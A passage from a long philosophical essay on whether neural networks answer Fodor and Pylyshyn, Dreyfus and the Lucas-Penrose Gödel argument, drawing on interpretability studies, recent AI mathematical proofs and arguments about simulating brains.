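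In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) disagree with claims of this kind. They retested a small network that Brenden Lake, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, and Marco Baroni had presented in 2023 as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. The network translates invented words into rows of coloured discs, and was trained on many small languages of this sort. For example, it might be given "dax" as a red disc, "dax blicket" as three red discs and "kiki" as a green disc, and then have to translate "kiki blicket".

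Goodale and Mascarenhas generated 100 new strings of words and tested the network on each with every assignment of colours to words. The network was always right on 51 strings, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. On one string, its accuracy was 62% when the least familiar colour was green and 16% when it was yellow. During training, words like "blicket" had always produced rows of between two and eight discs, and the network couldn't learn a word that meant "repeat nine times", or even "repeat once". When the researchers trained a new version without any words that meant "repeat four times", it couldn't reliably learn one afterwards, even though its training had included words for three and five.

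A person who understood "three times" and "five times" would surely understand "four times", so this network isn't systematic in the way people are. Goodale and Mascarenhas also say that current networks without special built-in constraints don't behave systematically, but their experiments don't show this, because they tested only one small network with a tiny vocabulary. Their only result for a language model is GPT-4's score of 58% on the original task in 2023, and GPT-4 is long out of date.

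Fodor and Pylyshyn also have an objection that better scores from neural networks wouldn't answer. Suppose a language has only four sentences, "Ann sees Ann", "Ann sees Bill", "Bill sees Ann" and "Bill sees Bill". A program could store them as a list and get everything right, but the list would not explain why every speaker knows all four rather than only three. Systematicity, for them, always concerned the system that produces the behaviour, so answering the objection requires examining how that system works.

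### What a symbol looks like in a list of numbers

A neural network stores everything as vectors, which are lists of numbers, and combining vectors by adding them loses the order of the parts. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) illustrate this problem and a solution in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, using pairs of letters where A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3. If the code for a pair is the sum of its letters, AC is 1 + 3 = 4 and CA is 3 + 1 = 4, so both pairs have the same code. Likewise, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same code if each is the sum of its word codes.

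Smolensky's solution is to give each position a code as well, and to multiply the letter by its position before adding. Let "first" be [1, 0] and "second" be [0, 1]:

- AC is 1 × [1, 0] + 3 × [0, 1] = [1, 3].
- CA is 3 × [1, 0] + 1 × [0, 1] = [3, 1].

The two codes now differ, and either letter is easy to recover from them. This is a tensor product representation, which combines "fillers", such as letters or words, with "roles", such as "first" or "subject". In a realistic case, the filler and role are both long vectors, and the tensor product multiplies every number in one by every number in the other.

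A network's vectors could contain symbol structures that nobody would notice by reading the numbers. Suppose a network replaces each code [x, y] with [x + y, x − y]. AC, coded as [1, 3], becomes [4, −2], and CA, coded as [3, 1], becomes [4, 2]. Half the sum of the two new numbers still gives the first letter, and half the difference gives the second. For AC, these are (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (4 + 2)/2 = 3. A network can easily undo such a change.

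### Replacing a network's vectors with an equation

McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, tested whether networks develop this structure on their own. They guessed which fillers and roles a network might be using and fitted a tensor product equation to the network's vectors. They then replaced those vectors with the equation's results and checked whether the network still gave the right answers.

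They began with small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. With roles that gave each letter's position from both ends, the equation's average accuracy was above 99% in eleven of the twelve combinations of task and network type and 97.3% in the other. An equation that ignored order did badly, which shows that the method can fail. The exception was when the networks had to put the letters in alphabetical order, a task for which the original order doesn't matter.

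One study examined the vector for the full stop at the end of a sentence or list in seven large language models. It trained a separate program to reconstruct the preceding words from that vector. The program did about as well or better with a version of the vector produced by an equation as with the model's own. For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", it made no mistakes with either.

The most thorough test was on one language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, with six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and English grammar. The researchers replaced its vectors for the whole problem, in every layer. Accuracy fell most in arithmetic, by 2.36%. They could also edit one part of a structure. For −2 + 3 × −4, the correct answer is −14. When they subtracted the code for 3 in its position and added the code for 8, the model usually answered −34, as if the problem were −2 + 8 × −4. In a grammar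 task, they made it treat "the economists stopped the polite tourists" as "the polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the model responded as intended 90.3% of the time on average. So the model was using the structure, and the researchers weren't just reading it into the numbers.

A further test, which bears directly on Fodor and Pylyshyn's fourth step, checked whether the networks had a separate code for every combination, like the unit for "John as the one who loves". If they did, an equation fitted without any example of C in third place would have no way to predict the code for C in third place. In nearly all the networks, the equation predicted such codes much better than chance, so those networks must have been combining fillers and roles in a regular way. The exceptions were one type of small network on the interleaving task and GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

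This is strong evidence against the claim that networks have no structured representations unless someone builds them in. But the researchers had to choose the roles by hand for each task, and the full test covered only one language model. All six tasks were already in symbols, which was also the weakness of Newell and Simon's experiments with chess, logic and letter arithmetic. The equation describes how the model represents the problem but not how it gets from there to the answer, so the study is better evidence of symbols than of rules.

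It doesn't fully answer Goodale and Mascarenhas either. McCoy and colleagues leave open how this structure arises during training, and they note that networks often generalize poorly to new combinations. In one earlier experiment, networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" was only ever the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. A network may learn a regular code for the combinations it has seen and still handle new ones badly. This is a real gap in a theory of the human mind, but it matters less for building a capable machine, since more varied training can correct many of these failures.

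### How networks add

Arithmetic is a good place to look for rules because everyone knows what the rules would be. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm found in a small network that had learned to add on a "clock" with 113 hours. On an ordinary clock, you can find the time five hours after nine by turning the hand 270 degrees for the nine and another 150 for the five. That makes 420 degrees, or one full turn plus 60 degrees, which points to two. The network did much the same, representing each number as an angle and combining the angles with school trigonometry, such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. It used several circles at once, with the hand moving at a different speed on each. Removing those circles from the calculation ruined the answers, while removing the rest did no harm.

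Nobody had programmed any trigonometry into the network. The researchers could write down its rules afterwards, and those rules were nothing like the ones people learn for adding.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that several language models do arithmetic using many individual units, each of which responds to a simple pattern and makes certain answers more likely. For 226 − 68, for example, one unit might boost answers between 150 and 180 and another might boost even numbers. No single unit was reliable, but together they usually picked out the right answer. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics", as opposed to one general method or a memorized table.

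The two results are compatible. The small network was trained only to add on one clock, using the same examples many thousands of times. A language model has to learn arithmetic along with everything else, and a collection of rough tricks may be good enough to predict the next word.

In a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers found that the model added 36 and 59 along two paths, one for the approximate size of the answer and one for its last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described the school method of carrying the 1. Dreyfus's flight instructors similarly taught one order for scanning the instruments and used another. A language model can also write out its working line by line, and then it may actually follow the school method. In that case it resembles Smolensky's conscious rule interpreter, which runs on top of something that doesn't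 work by those rules.

A network that adds correctly may have tacit knowledge of the rules of addition. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) takes this category from the philosopher Martin Davies and places it between explicit knowledge of a rule and mere conformity to it. A program has explicit knowledge of a rule if the rule is stored in it for the program to look up. It merely conforms to the rule if its answers fit. It has tacit knowledge if something inside it that corresponds to the rule causes its answers, even though the rule isn't written anywhere. One sign of tacit knowledge is that researchers can change the internal state and get the appropriate change in behaviour. In one experiment Budding discusses, researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, and it then said that people walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate.

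By this standard, the clock network had tacit knowledge of a rule for adding angles. The language models in the heuristics study merely conformed to the rules of addition, but had tacit knowledge of many small rules about ranges and digits. Neither had explicit knowledge. Whether a network "works by rules" therefore depends on the network, the task, and whether rules count if nobody wrote or consulted them.

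### Whether networks answer Dreyfus

The success of neural networks supports Dreyfus's case against hand-written rules, and Fodor and Pylyshyn listed the Dreyfus brothers among connectionism's unlikely supporters as early as 1988. But neural networks run on digital computers, so their success also undermines his doubts about what such machines could do.

He was right to worry that a network might generalize differently from a person. The story of the network that learned the weather instead of the tanks may be a legend, but Budding describes a documented case in which an image classifier recognized horses by a watermark on the horse pictures in its training data. Such mistakes are a reason to test networks carefully, but better data might still correct them.

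Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, argues that networks avoid Dreyfus's objection but have a different problem. In a language model, a mechanism called attention scores how relevant each word is to the word being processed. It turns the scores into shares that add up to 1 and draws on each word in proportion to its share. When the model reads "the box was in the pen", it can give a large share to "toy" from a few sentences earlier. Shakeri grants that this picks out what is relevant without an endless regress of rules, and that Dreyfus was partly wrong about what engineers would achieve.

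Shakeri draws on Martin Heidegger to argue that the model calculates relevance without caring about it. People care about things because they have lives to lead. A model has nothing at stake, so Shakeri thinks it can't question whether it should be optimizing at all. It can handle uncertainty, for example by assigning 60% probability to one interpretation and 40% to another, but not ambiguity, where a situation calls for a commitment rather than a probability.

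This may well be right as an account of what machines lack, but it is harder to say what they would be unable to do as a result. A chess program that gives one move a 60% chance of being best still has to play a move, and people also act while unsure. A language model can write that a decision about a dying parent isn't about maximizing anything, and its advice may be good. Shakeri would reply that the model still doesn't care, but superintelligence is a matter of performance, and Shakeri has already granted that the engineering works. The objection would count against superintelligence only if there were many tasks that nobody can do well without caring, and someone would have to name those tasks and test machines on them.

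Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, is closer to Dreyfus's original argument:

1. Suppose a set of rules that people can read completely described what a large language model does.
2. That set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system.
3. But expert systems are strictly weaker than large language models.
4. So there is no such set of rules, and the valuable abilities of language models are exactly those that rules can't capture.

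Step 3 is true of every expert system built so far, but the conclusion requires it to be true of every expert system that could be built, and history can't show that. An adequate set of rules might exist but be far too long for a team of programmers to find.

Even if there is no such set, it doesn't follow that the valuable abilities are "exactly" the unexplained ones. The clock network could add just as well after researchers had explained it. The tasks that McCoy and colleagues captured so closely with an equation include running computer code, which is among the most valuable things language models do. History does support the more modest claim that language models became better than expert systems through abilities that nobody had managed to write down as rules, and that most of these abilities still haven't been written down.

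Cheng also argues that the obstacle is one of principle, using the ancient Chinese story of Cook Ding, a highly skilled butcher. The correct angle for the butcher's wrist depends on the width of the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the knife is, which depends on the force of the last cut, and so on. Cheng concludes that separate if-then rules can't capture quantities that continuously depend on one another. But Cheng's other example of such a system is a language model, which runs on a digital computer as a long series of exact, separate steps. Discrete rules evidently can capture it, to whatever precision the computer uses. These are rules about numbers, which a master couldn't pass on to an apprentice. This is the distinction between the rule thesis and the computation thesis, and Cheng's argument works only against the rule thesis.

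### Whether they revive Newell and Simon

McCoy and colleagues favour a view that Smolensky proposed in 1988, that networks come close to being symbol systems without quite being them. They consider but reject Newell and Simon's view that every intelligent system needs symbols, which their results might seem to support if networks become good at logic and code by developing symbol structures of their own.

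One surprising piece of their evidence comes from the program that reconstructed complicated sentences from GPT-OSS's full stops. Although it had been trained only on the model's own vectors, it was right 71% of the time with those and 96% of the time with the equation's version. This is probably because the model's vectors contain a blurred copy of a symbol structure, which the equation sharpens. The blur may be just noise, or it may be useful, since many distinctions in language are matters of degree.

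Newell and Simon also required symbols to designate things. The code for "spy as subject" in GPT-OSS tracks a word in a sentence. These experiments don't address whether it also designates spies.

Another possibility, raised by Griffiths and colleagues, is that language models have symbol structures because they learned from text and code written by people who use symbols. If so, the models show what it takes to imitate people at symbolic tasks, but provide little evidence about what intelligence requires in general. An intelligent system that had learned only from seeing and moving might have no such structures.

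Newell and Simon's programme gets even less support as a way of building machines. Nobody wrote the symbol structures into GPT-OSS, and researchers described them in this detail only several years after models of this type came into use.

We can learn little about people from these results so far. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the brain might use similar structures, since so many kinds of network develop them, but they say that finding out would require brain recordings.

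## The argument from Gödel's theorem that human insight is not algorithmic

A neural network running on a digital computer carries out an algorithm, even if nobody wrote any rules about its subject matter. An argument that no algorithm can match the human mind would therefore apply to networks as much as to Newell and Simon's programs. The best-known argument of this kind starts from Gödel's theorem, an undisputed result in mathematical logic. Lucas published the argument in 1961, and Penrose developed it in two later books.

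### What Gödel proved

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them, all exact enough that a computer can check any proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Kurt Gödel showed that no formal system can capture all of mathematics, as Wolchover (2026) notes in *What Do Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* If a system is consistent and strong enough for simple arithmetic, there is a true statement about whole numbers that it can't prove.

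Gödel found a way to make statements about numbers double as statements about proofs. Suppose the symbol "0" has the code 1 and "=" has the code 2. The formula 0 = 0 then becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, with one prime number for each position. Every number has only one prime factorization, so anyone can recover the formula from 90. Whole proofs have code numbers too, so "this formula has a proof in system F" becomes a very complicated claim about numbers. Gödel then constructed a formula, G, that amounts to "G has no proof in F".

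If F proved G, that proof could be checked within F, which would let F prove that G has a proof in F. That contradicts G. So if F is consistent, it doesn't prove G. G is therefore true, because G is the statement that G has no proof in F.

The same reasoning can be carried out within F, so F can prove the conditional "if F is consistent, then G is true". If F could also prove that it is consistent, it would prove G, which is impossible. A consistent system of this kind therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

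### Lucas: the mind has the last word

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, drew a conclusion about minds:

1. A machine works by a definite set of rules, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, the system has a Gödel formula, which the machine can't produce as true.
3. A human mind can see that this formula is true.
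4. So no machine can do everything a mind can do, and minds are not machines.

An obvious reply is to add the missing formula to the machine as a new axiom, but that makes a different machine with its own Gödel formula. A machine with a routine for adding Gödel formulas without end also has one, because the routine is itself a definite rule. Lucas compared the dispute to a game in which whoever claims that the mind is a machine has to move first, by specifying one machine and sticking to it.

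In 1950 Turing had called such a victory a "petty triumph" over a single machine, since some other machine could always supply the answer. Lucas replied that the question is whether minds and machines are the same, not which are superior, and that even one trivial difference settles it.

This reply leaves the argument with little force against superintelligence. Lucas allowed that machines might come to outdo human minds in nearly all respects, and insisted on only one exception. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* points out that if Lucas is right, nobody can build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as people. But superintelligence requires a machine to beat the best humans at *nearly* all cognitive tasks, so a superintelligent machine could still fail to recognize its own Gödel formula. If the argument works, it refutes the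 computation thesis but not the performance thesis. Even the simulation thesis might survive, since a simulated mathematician who missed one enormous formula would still behave about as intelligently as the original.

### Penrose: a procedure applied to itself

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) looked back on the paper and admitted that a theorem of Turing's would have been easier to prove and applies to machines directly. Penrose took that approach in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), with an argument about computations that never halt. A search for an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers will never halt, and anyone can see why. A search for a whole number that is not the sum of four squares will never halt either, but it took a proof by Lagrange to show this.

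Imagine a numbered list of all the programs that take one number as input, and let C₅(8) be what program 5 does when given the number 8. Penrose's reasoning is then:

1. Suppose that a sound procedure, A, contains every method mathematicians have for establishing that a computation never halts. Given two numbers q and n, A halts only if C_q(n) never halts. If A can't tell, it runs forever.
2. Give A the same number twice. A(n, n) is a computation on one number, so it must be somewhere on the list, say at number 57. For every n, A(n, n) is then the same computation as C₅₇(n).
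3. Let n be 57. Now A(57, 57) and C₅₇(57) are the same computation.
4. If this computation halted, A would have certified that it never halts, which would be false. A is sound, so the computation never halts.
5. A therefore runs forever on this case and can't certify that C₅₇(57) never halts.
6. Mathematicians who know that A is sound can follow steps 2 to 5, and so can establish that C₅₇(57) never halts.
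7. So A doesn't contain all their methods, which contradicts step 1.

Steps 2 to 5 are essentially Turing's proof. The problem is step 6, which requires the mathematicians to know that A is sound. Penrose recognized this and at first concluded only that mathematicians don't use a *knowably* sound procedure. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, accepts this conclusion but adds that it is no threat to AI. If our reasoning follows some sound procedure, we should expect that we can't establish the procedure's soundness by that reasoning alone.

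### Could we know that the procedure is sound?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had made the basic objection by 1960. For any machine, a person can prove that *if* the machine is consistent, its Gödel formula is true, but the machine can prove that too. To go further and prove the formula itself, the person has to know that the machine is consistent, and for a complicated machine there may be no way to find out.

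Penrose answered that mathematicians would not rely on rules they found fundamentally dubious. He argued that they can see that each axiom is true and each rule of inference is valid, and therefore that the whole system is sound. Chalmers finds this one of the least convincing parts of the book, because it assumes that the procedure comes as a tidy list of axioms and rules. The procedure might instead be a simulation of an entire brain that takes in a statement and outputs "yes" or "no". Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules might be as complicated as the brain.

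Mathematicians insist that each step of a published proof be clear, but the process in their heads that finds and accepts such proofs can be unclear to everyone, including them. Similarly, a large language model can write a proof in which every line is obvious, yet nobody could inspect its billions of weights and conclude that it will never accept a bad proof.

Chalmers thinks it wouldn't help Penrose's argument if neuroscientists worked out which procedure a mathematician's brain follows, because the mathematician would then be using information from outside. A system can, without contradiction, learn from brain scans something that it couldn't have proved by itself.

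In *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995), the logician Feferman also found technical mistakes in Penrose's logic, and Penrose accepted some of the corrections. Feferman thought a computational model of the mind was extremely implausible, but said that Penrose's argument did not support that opinion.

*Shadows of the Mind* has a second argument, which Chalmers takes more seriously because it doesn't require anyone to inspect a procedure and find it sound. Suppose a mathematician knows that a formal system F captures her reasoning, and that her reasoning is sound. Then she knows that F is sound, and that F′, the system formed by adding the true statement "I am F" to F, is sound too. She can therefore see that the Gödel formula of F′ is true. But F′ can't prove that formula, and a mathematician who is F and knows it can prove exactly what F′ can. The contradiction seems to show that nobody could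 discover that they are a particular formal system.

Chalmers, following discussions with Daryl McCullough, blames a different assumption, that she knows beyond doubt that her reasoning is sound. That assumption leads to a contradiction even if she isn't a formal system at all. By Gödel's method she can construct a sentence, S, that amounts to "I do not believe S". She then reasons:

1. If I believed S, I would also believe that I believe it.
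2. I would believe what S amounts to as well, which is that I don't believe it. So my beliefs would be inconsistent.
3. My beliefs are certainly consistent, so I don't believe S.
4. But that is just what S amounts to, so S is true.

She now believes S, and her beliefs are inconsistent after all. These steps don't assume that her mind is computational, so a mind that ran on exotic physics or an immaterial soul would have the same problem. People may well be sound when they reason carefully about arithmetic, but they can't be certain that they are, in the way both of Penrose's arguments require.

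### Fallible mathematicians

People's mathematical beliefs may not even be consistent. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms he took to be truths of logic. In 1902, when the second volume of this work was at the printer, Bertrand Russell wrote to him that the axioms led to a contradiction. Frege's case shows that a careful expert's sense that axioms are true doesn't guarantee that they are true, or even consistent.

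Lucas anticipated this objection. An inconsistent formal system can prove anything, whereas people who notice a contradiction try to get rid of it, so he compared their inconsistencies to the occasional malfunctions of a machine. That is a reasonable description of Frege, who conceded the point at once. But a machine could also detect contradictions and withdraw an axiom, and Lucas discussed a proposal for such a machine. He answered that its rules for adding and dropping axioms are themselves definite, so it would still have a Gödel formula. This requires the rules to be sound in the long run, and a machine could revise its axioms as sensibly as Frege did without any guarantee that they are.

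Chalmers chose not to rely on human error. If human unsoundness were the argument's only flaw, no sound system could match people's grasp of arithmetic, so people would owe part of that grasp to their mistakes. He finds this implausible, and we need not accept it, because the objection about knowing one's own soundness also applies to perfect reasoners.

Years before Lucas wrote, Turing had seen how heavily the argument depends on infallibility. In a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, he said that a machine expected to be infallible can't also be intelligent. He added that several theorems show almost exactly that, but that they have no bearing on how intelligent a machine can be if it isn't expected to be infallible. Mathematicians guess, try things out and sometimes publish errors, and Turing thought it only fair to allow machines to do the same.

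### Gödel's own conclusion, and what Penrose proposes instead

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion than Lucas or Penrose. In a 1951 lecture he argued that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that no human mind can ever solve. He believed the first, but he knew the theorem proves only that one or the other is true. He also allowed that a machine equal to human mathematical intuition might exist, and that people might even discover it, though they could never prove it was equal.

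Penrose's argument requires a physical process that no computer can simulate. With the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed that quantum states form in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons, and collapse through an undiscovered effect of gravity. They have continued to defend the theory, but it remains a minority view. Many physicists doubt that such delicate states could last long enough in a warm brain, and nobody has found a process in neurons, or anywhere else in nature, that is known to be impossible to simulate on a computer. Chalmers adds that the theory does little to explain consciousness, Penrose's real target, because it is no clearer why quantum processes in microtubules should produce experience than why computation should.

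### What AI proved in 2026

Penrose thought that mathematicians use noncomputable insight throughout mathematics, not only when logicians discuss Gödel formulas. If so, one would expect computers to be good at calculation and to get stuck wherever a proof needs a new idea, but their record in mathematics has largely contradicted this.

In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. It proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, are fatally flawed, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. On October 6 the company released 372 more results. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems it is impractical to find even slightly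 better approximations than the known ones, as the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recounts in *The Mathocalypse*. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her, described the machine's central construction as "some alien craziness".

A month later came a conjecture that Aaronson himself had posed with Andris Ambainis. Physical Superintelligence's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains it with a dial wired to on-off switches. On one such dial, the reading is

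0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃,

where each x is 1 if its switch is on and 0 if it is off. Flipping switch 4 always moves the reading by 0.5, while flipping switch 1 moves it by 0.2, and only when switch 2 is on. The conjecture is that if the reading varies much at all, some switch must have a fair amount of influence, however many switches there are. It follows that on yes-or-no questions about random data, a quantum computer can't get by with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. The company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of a run.

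A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are spread out. For example, there are 168 primes below 1,000, where a standard formula predicts about 178. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the hypothesis gives the best possible limit on how far such counts can stray from their expected values. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude and released the proof as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

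The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Volunteers confirmed that the code compiles, that the statement it proves is exactly the Riemann hypothesis, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. Two of the checkers have been proved never to accept a false proof. The proof of this guarantee assumes set theory, and by Gödel's second theorem it had to assume something of the kind. Mathematicians are no better off than Lean here, since they can't prove the consistency of everything they rely on either.

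Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson says researchers had regarded this question since the 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP, the most famous problem in computer science. The next day, OpenAI determined how fast anyone can multiply two large square tables of numbers. The school method takes about n³ steps for tables with n rows, and the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4. For n = 1,000, this reduces a billion steps to roughly 6 million, ignoring constant factors. The harder half was proving that no method can do better. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson says he had never expected that to be much easier than P versus NP.

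### A limit in principle and a ceiling in practice

None of this refutes the theorem that Penrose started from. Every sound procedure, including the systems that proved these results, still has truths it can't certify. The Riemann hypothesis didn't test this limit, because Lean's formal system turned out to be strong enough to prove it. A machine could prove every theorem that mathematicians have ever published and still have a Gödel formula it couldn't prove.

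The results do undermine the inference from Penrose's premise to a practical limit on machine mathematics. The unprovable truths that Gödel's method produces are rarely ones that anybody was looking for. Almost all ordinary mathematics can be proved from standard axioms, and the proofs are hard to find because there are so many possible proofs to search through. Computers now do some of this better than people who had spent their careers on the problems.

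A defender of Penrose could say that the insight came from people, and this has some force in the case of the Riemann hypothesis. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, cites a Quanta Magazine report that Alpöge, an expert in number theory, guided Claude repeatedly over several months. But according to the same report, most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. The models also learned from centuries of human mathematics, so perhaps their results depend on the human insight that went into it. If so, they still solved problems that had defeated everyone who supplied that insight, so depending on it does not much limit what machines can do.

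De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, so AI hasn't really proved the Riemann hypothesis. The written versions of Alpöge's proof run to more than 250,000 pages, and it will be a long time before anyone understands the whole argument. Penrose might welcome their point, since he thinks computers lack understanding. But his argument was about which truths a procedure can establish, and if a machine can establish the truth of the Riemann hypothesis without understanding it, then understanding isn't necessary for establishing such truths.

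People can also understand some of the machines' proofs. The day after Physical Superintelligence announced its result, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) published an exposition of the proof, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, which organizes it around four main steps and connects each to earlier work. They had proved a special case in August, and told the company that the full proof brings everything together "in a rather magical way". People would call the proof insightful if a person had found it.

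### Bringsjord: can a computer create a higher kind of mind?

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord used the theory of computation to argue against the later steps of Chalmers's argument for superintelligence. Logicians rank machines by what they could compute with unlimited time and memory. Every ordinary computer is in the same class as a Turing machine. A machine in a higher class could do things that no Turing machine can, such as deciding for every program whether it ever halts. As Chalmers reports it, Bringsjord's main argument is that a Turing-level system can never create a system of a higher class, so a series of machines starting with ordinary AI will never reach AI++. His secondary argument is that people are in a higher class, which would mean that ordinary AI can't reach human level.

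Chalmers gives four replies. Two of them apply his point that AI need not be computational, so engineers or their machines could use higher-class natural processes if any exist. In another, he says there is little reason to put people in the higher class. Bringsjord has elsewhere used Gödelian arguments to put them there, but Chalmers thinks those arguments fail for the reasons he gave against Penrose.

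His remaining reply is the most important, and it would hold even if higher-class machines were impossible. Intelligence in the ordinary sense varies widely within a single class. If people are Turing-level systems, then mice, apes, ordinary adults and Einstein are all in the same class, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that Einstein was near the top of it. A system in a higher class can also be less intelligent in the ordinary sense. A device that did nothing but correctly answer every question about halting would be in a higher class than any computer, but it couldn't plan a holiday or understand a joke.

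Claude's record on the Riemann hypothesis is a small example of improvement within a class. The hypothesis is that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, an infinite set of points, all lie on one line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove this that summer and failed. Claude did raise the share of zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. By late November, Alpöge and Claude had proved the hypothesis for all of them, with Claude still running on ordinary computers.

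## Whether a computer could simulate a brain

Penrose doubted that a computer could simulate a brain because he believed that neurons use undiscovered physics. Another old doubt is based only on ordinary physics. Voltages and chemical concentrations in a brain vary smoothly, while a digital computer passes through separate states, so a program could never copy a brain exactly. But the simulation thesis requires only a copy close enough to behave as intelligently, so the inexactness would matter only if it made the copy behave less intelligently.

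### Continuous brains and discrete computers

Turing answered this objection in 1950, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He agreed that the nervous system is not a discrete machine, and that a small error about the size of an impulse reaching a neuron may make a large difference to the size of the impulse that leaves it. But he thought that someone who could only ask questions could not use the difference between a discrete machine and a continuous one to tell them apart.

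His example was the differential analyser, a calculating machine that represented numbers by smoothly varying quantities, such as how far a shaft had turned. Its answers were slightly off, and not always by the same amount. If you ask it for π, which is about 3.1416, a digital computer can't predict exactly what it will type. But the computer can give the right sort of answer by choosing at random, with suitable probabilities:

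| Answer | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

Nobody has a table like this for a brain, so a simulation would have to produce the right sort of behaviour by imitating the brain's parts. According to a later argument, noise may limit how precise the imitation needs to be. Suppose a neuron's voltage varies over 100 millivolts, and random molecular motion shifts it by about a tenth of a millivolt. The neuron can't reliably use differences much smaller than that. A computer that stores the voltage as a 16-bit number divides the range into 65,536 steps of about 0.0015 millivolts, each about 1/65 the size of the noise.

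Groups of neurons can partly overcome noise by averaging. Ten thousand independent readings reduce it by a factor of 100, and 16 bits would then be barely enough. But another 16 bits make the steps 65,536 times finer, so a computer can easily exceed the precision gained by averaging. If the noise does something useful, the program can add random numbers of the right size.

In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) defend a newer form of the objection, which they take from Alexander Lerchner. A robot's sensors turn light and pressure into smoothly varying voltages, a converter turns the voltages into separate numbers, and the program handles only the numbers. They conclude that the program can't be conscious. This doesn't contradict Turing, whose reply was about behaviour, and they accept that computational descriptions can be extremely accurate.

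### One trajectory and a typical one

Turing's remark about small errors points to a more serious problem than continuity. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until they change everything. For example, take a number x between 0 and 1, replace it with 4x(1 − x), and keep going. Here are two runs whose starting numbers differ by 0.0001:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
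| First run | 0.3000 | 0.8400 | 0.0879 | 0.0434 | 0.9883 | 0.0464 |
| Second run | 0.3001 | 0.8402 | 0.0860 | 0.0096 | 0.5002 | 1.0000 |

By step 14, one number is near the bottom of the range and the other is at the top. The error roughly doubles at each step, so measuring the starting number a thousand times more accurately extends the prediction by only about ten steps.

Yet the two runs are statistically alike. For almost any starting number, the sequence averages 0.5 in the long run, with about 20% of its values below 0.1 and another 20% above 0.9. A computer that starts from a slightly wrong number soon departs from the correct sequence, but it still produces a typical one.

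An intelligent machine needs to follow only a typical trajectory of a brain, whereas predicting what a particular person will say at lunch next Tuesday would require the exact trajectory of that person's brain. If a few molecules in Einstein's brain had moved differently one morning, he might have had different thoughts that day, but he would still have been a great physicist. The brain's own noise constantly shifts it from one trajectory to another, and people stay about as intelligent as before.

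A wrong equation does more damage than a wrong starting number. If you replace the 4 with 3.2, the sequence soon settles into alternating between about 0.51 and 0.80, unlike the original. So chaos doesn't prevent a computer from producing typical brain behaviour, provided someone can find accurate enough equations.

### The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle

In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computing machine operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every finitely realizable physical system. This is now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. It goes far beyond the Church-Turing thesis, which concerns only procedures a person could carry out by rote. Deutsch showed that a Turing machine can't perfectly simulate quantum systems, and he described a universal quantum computer that could.

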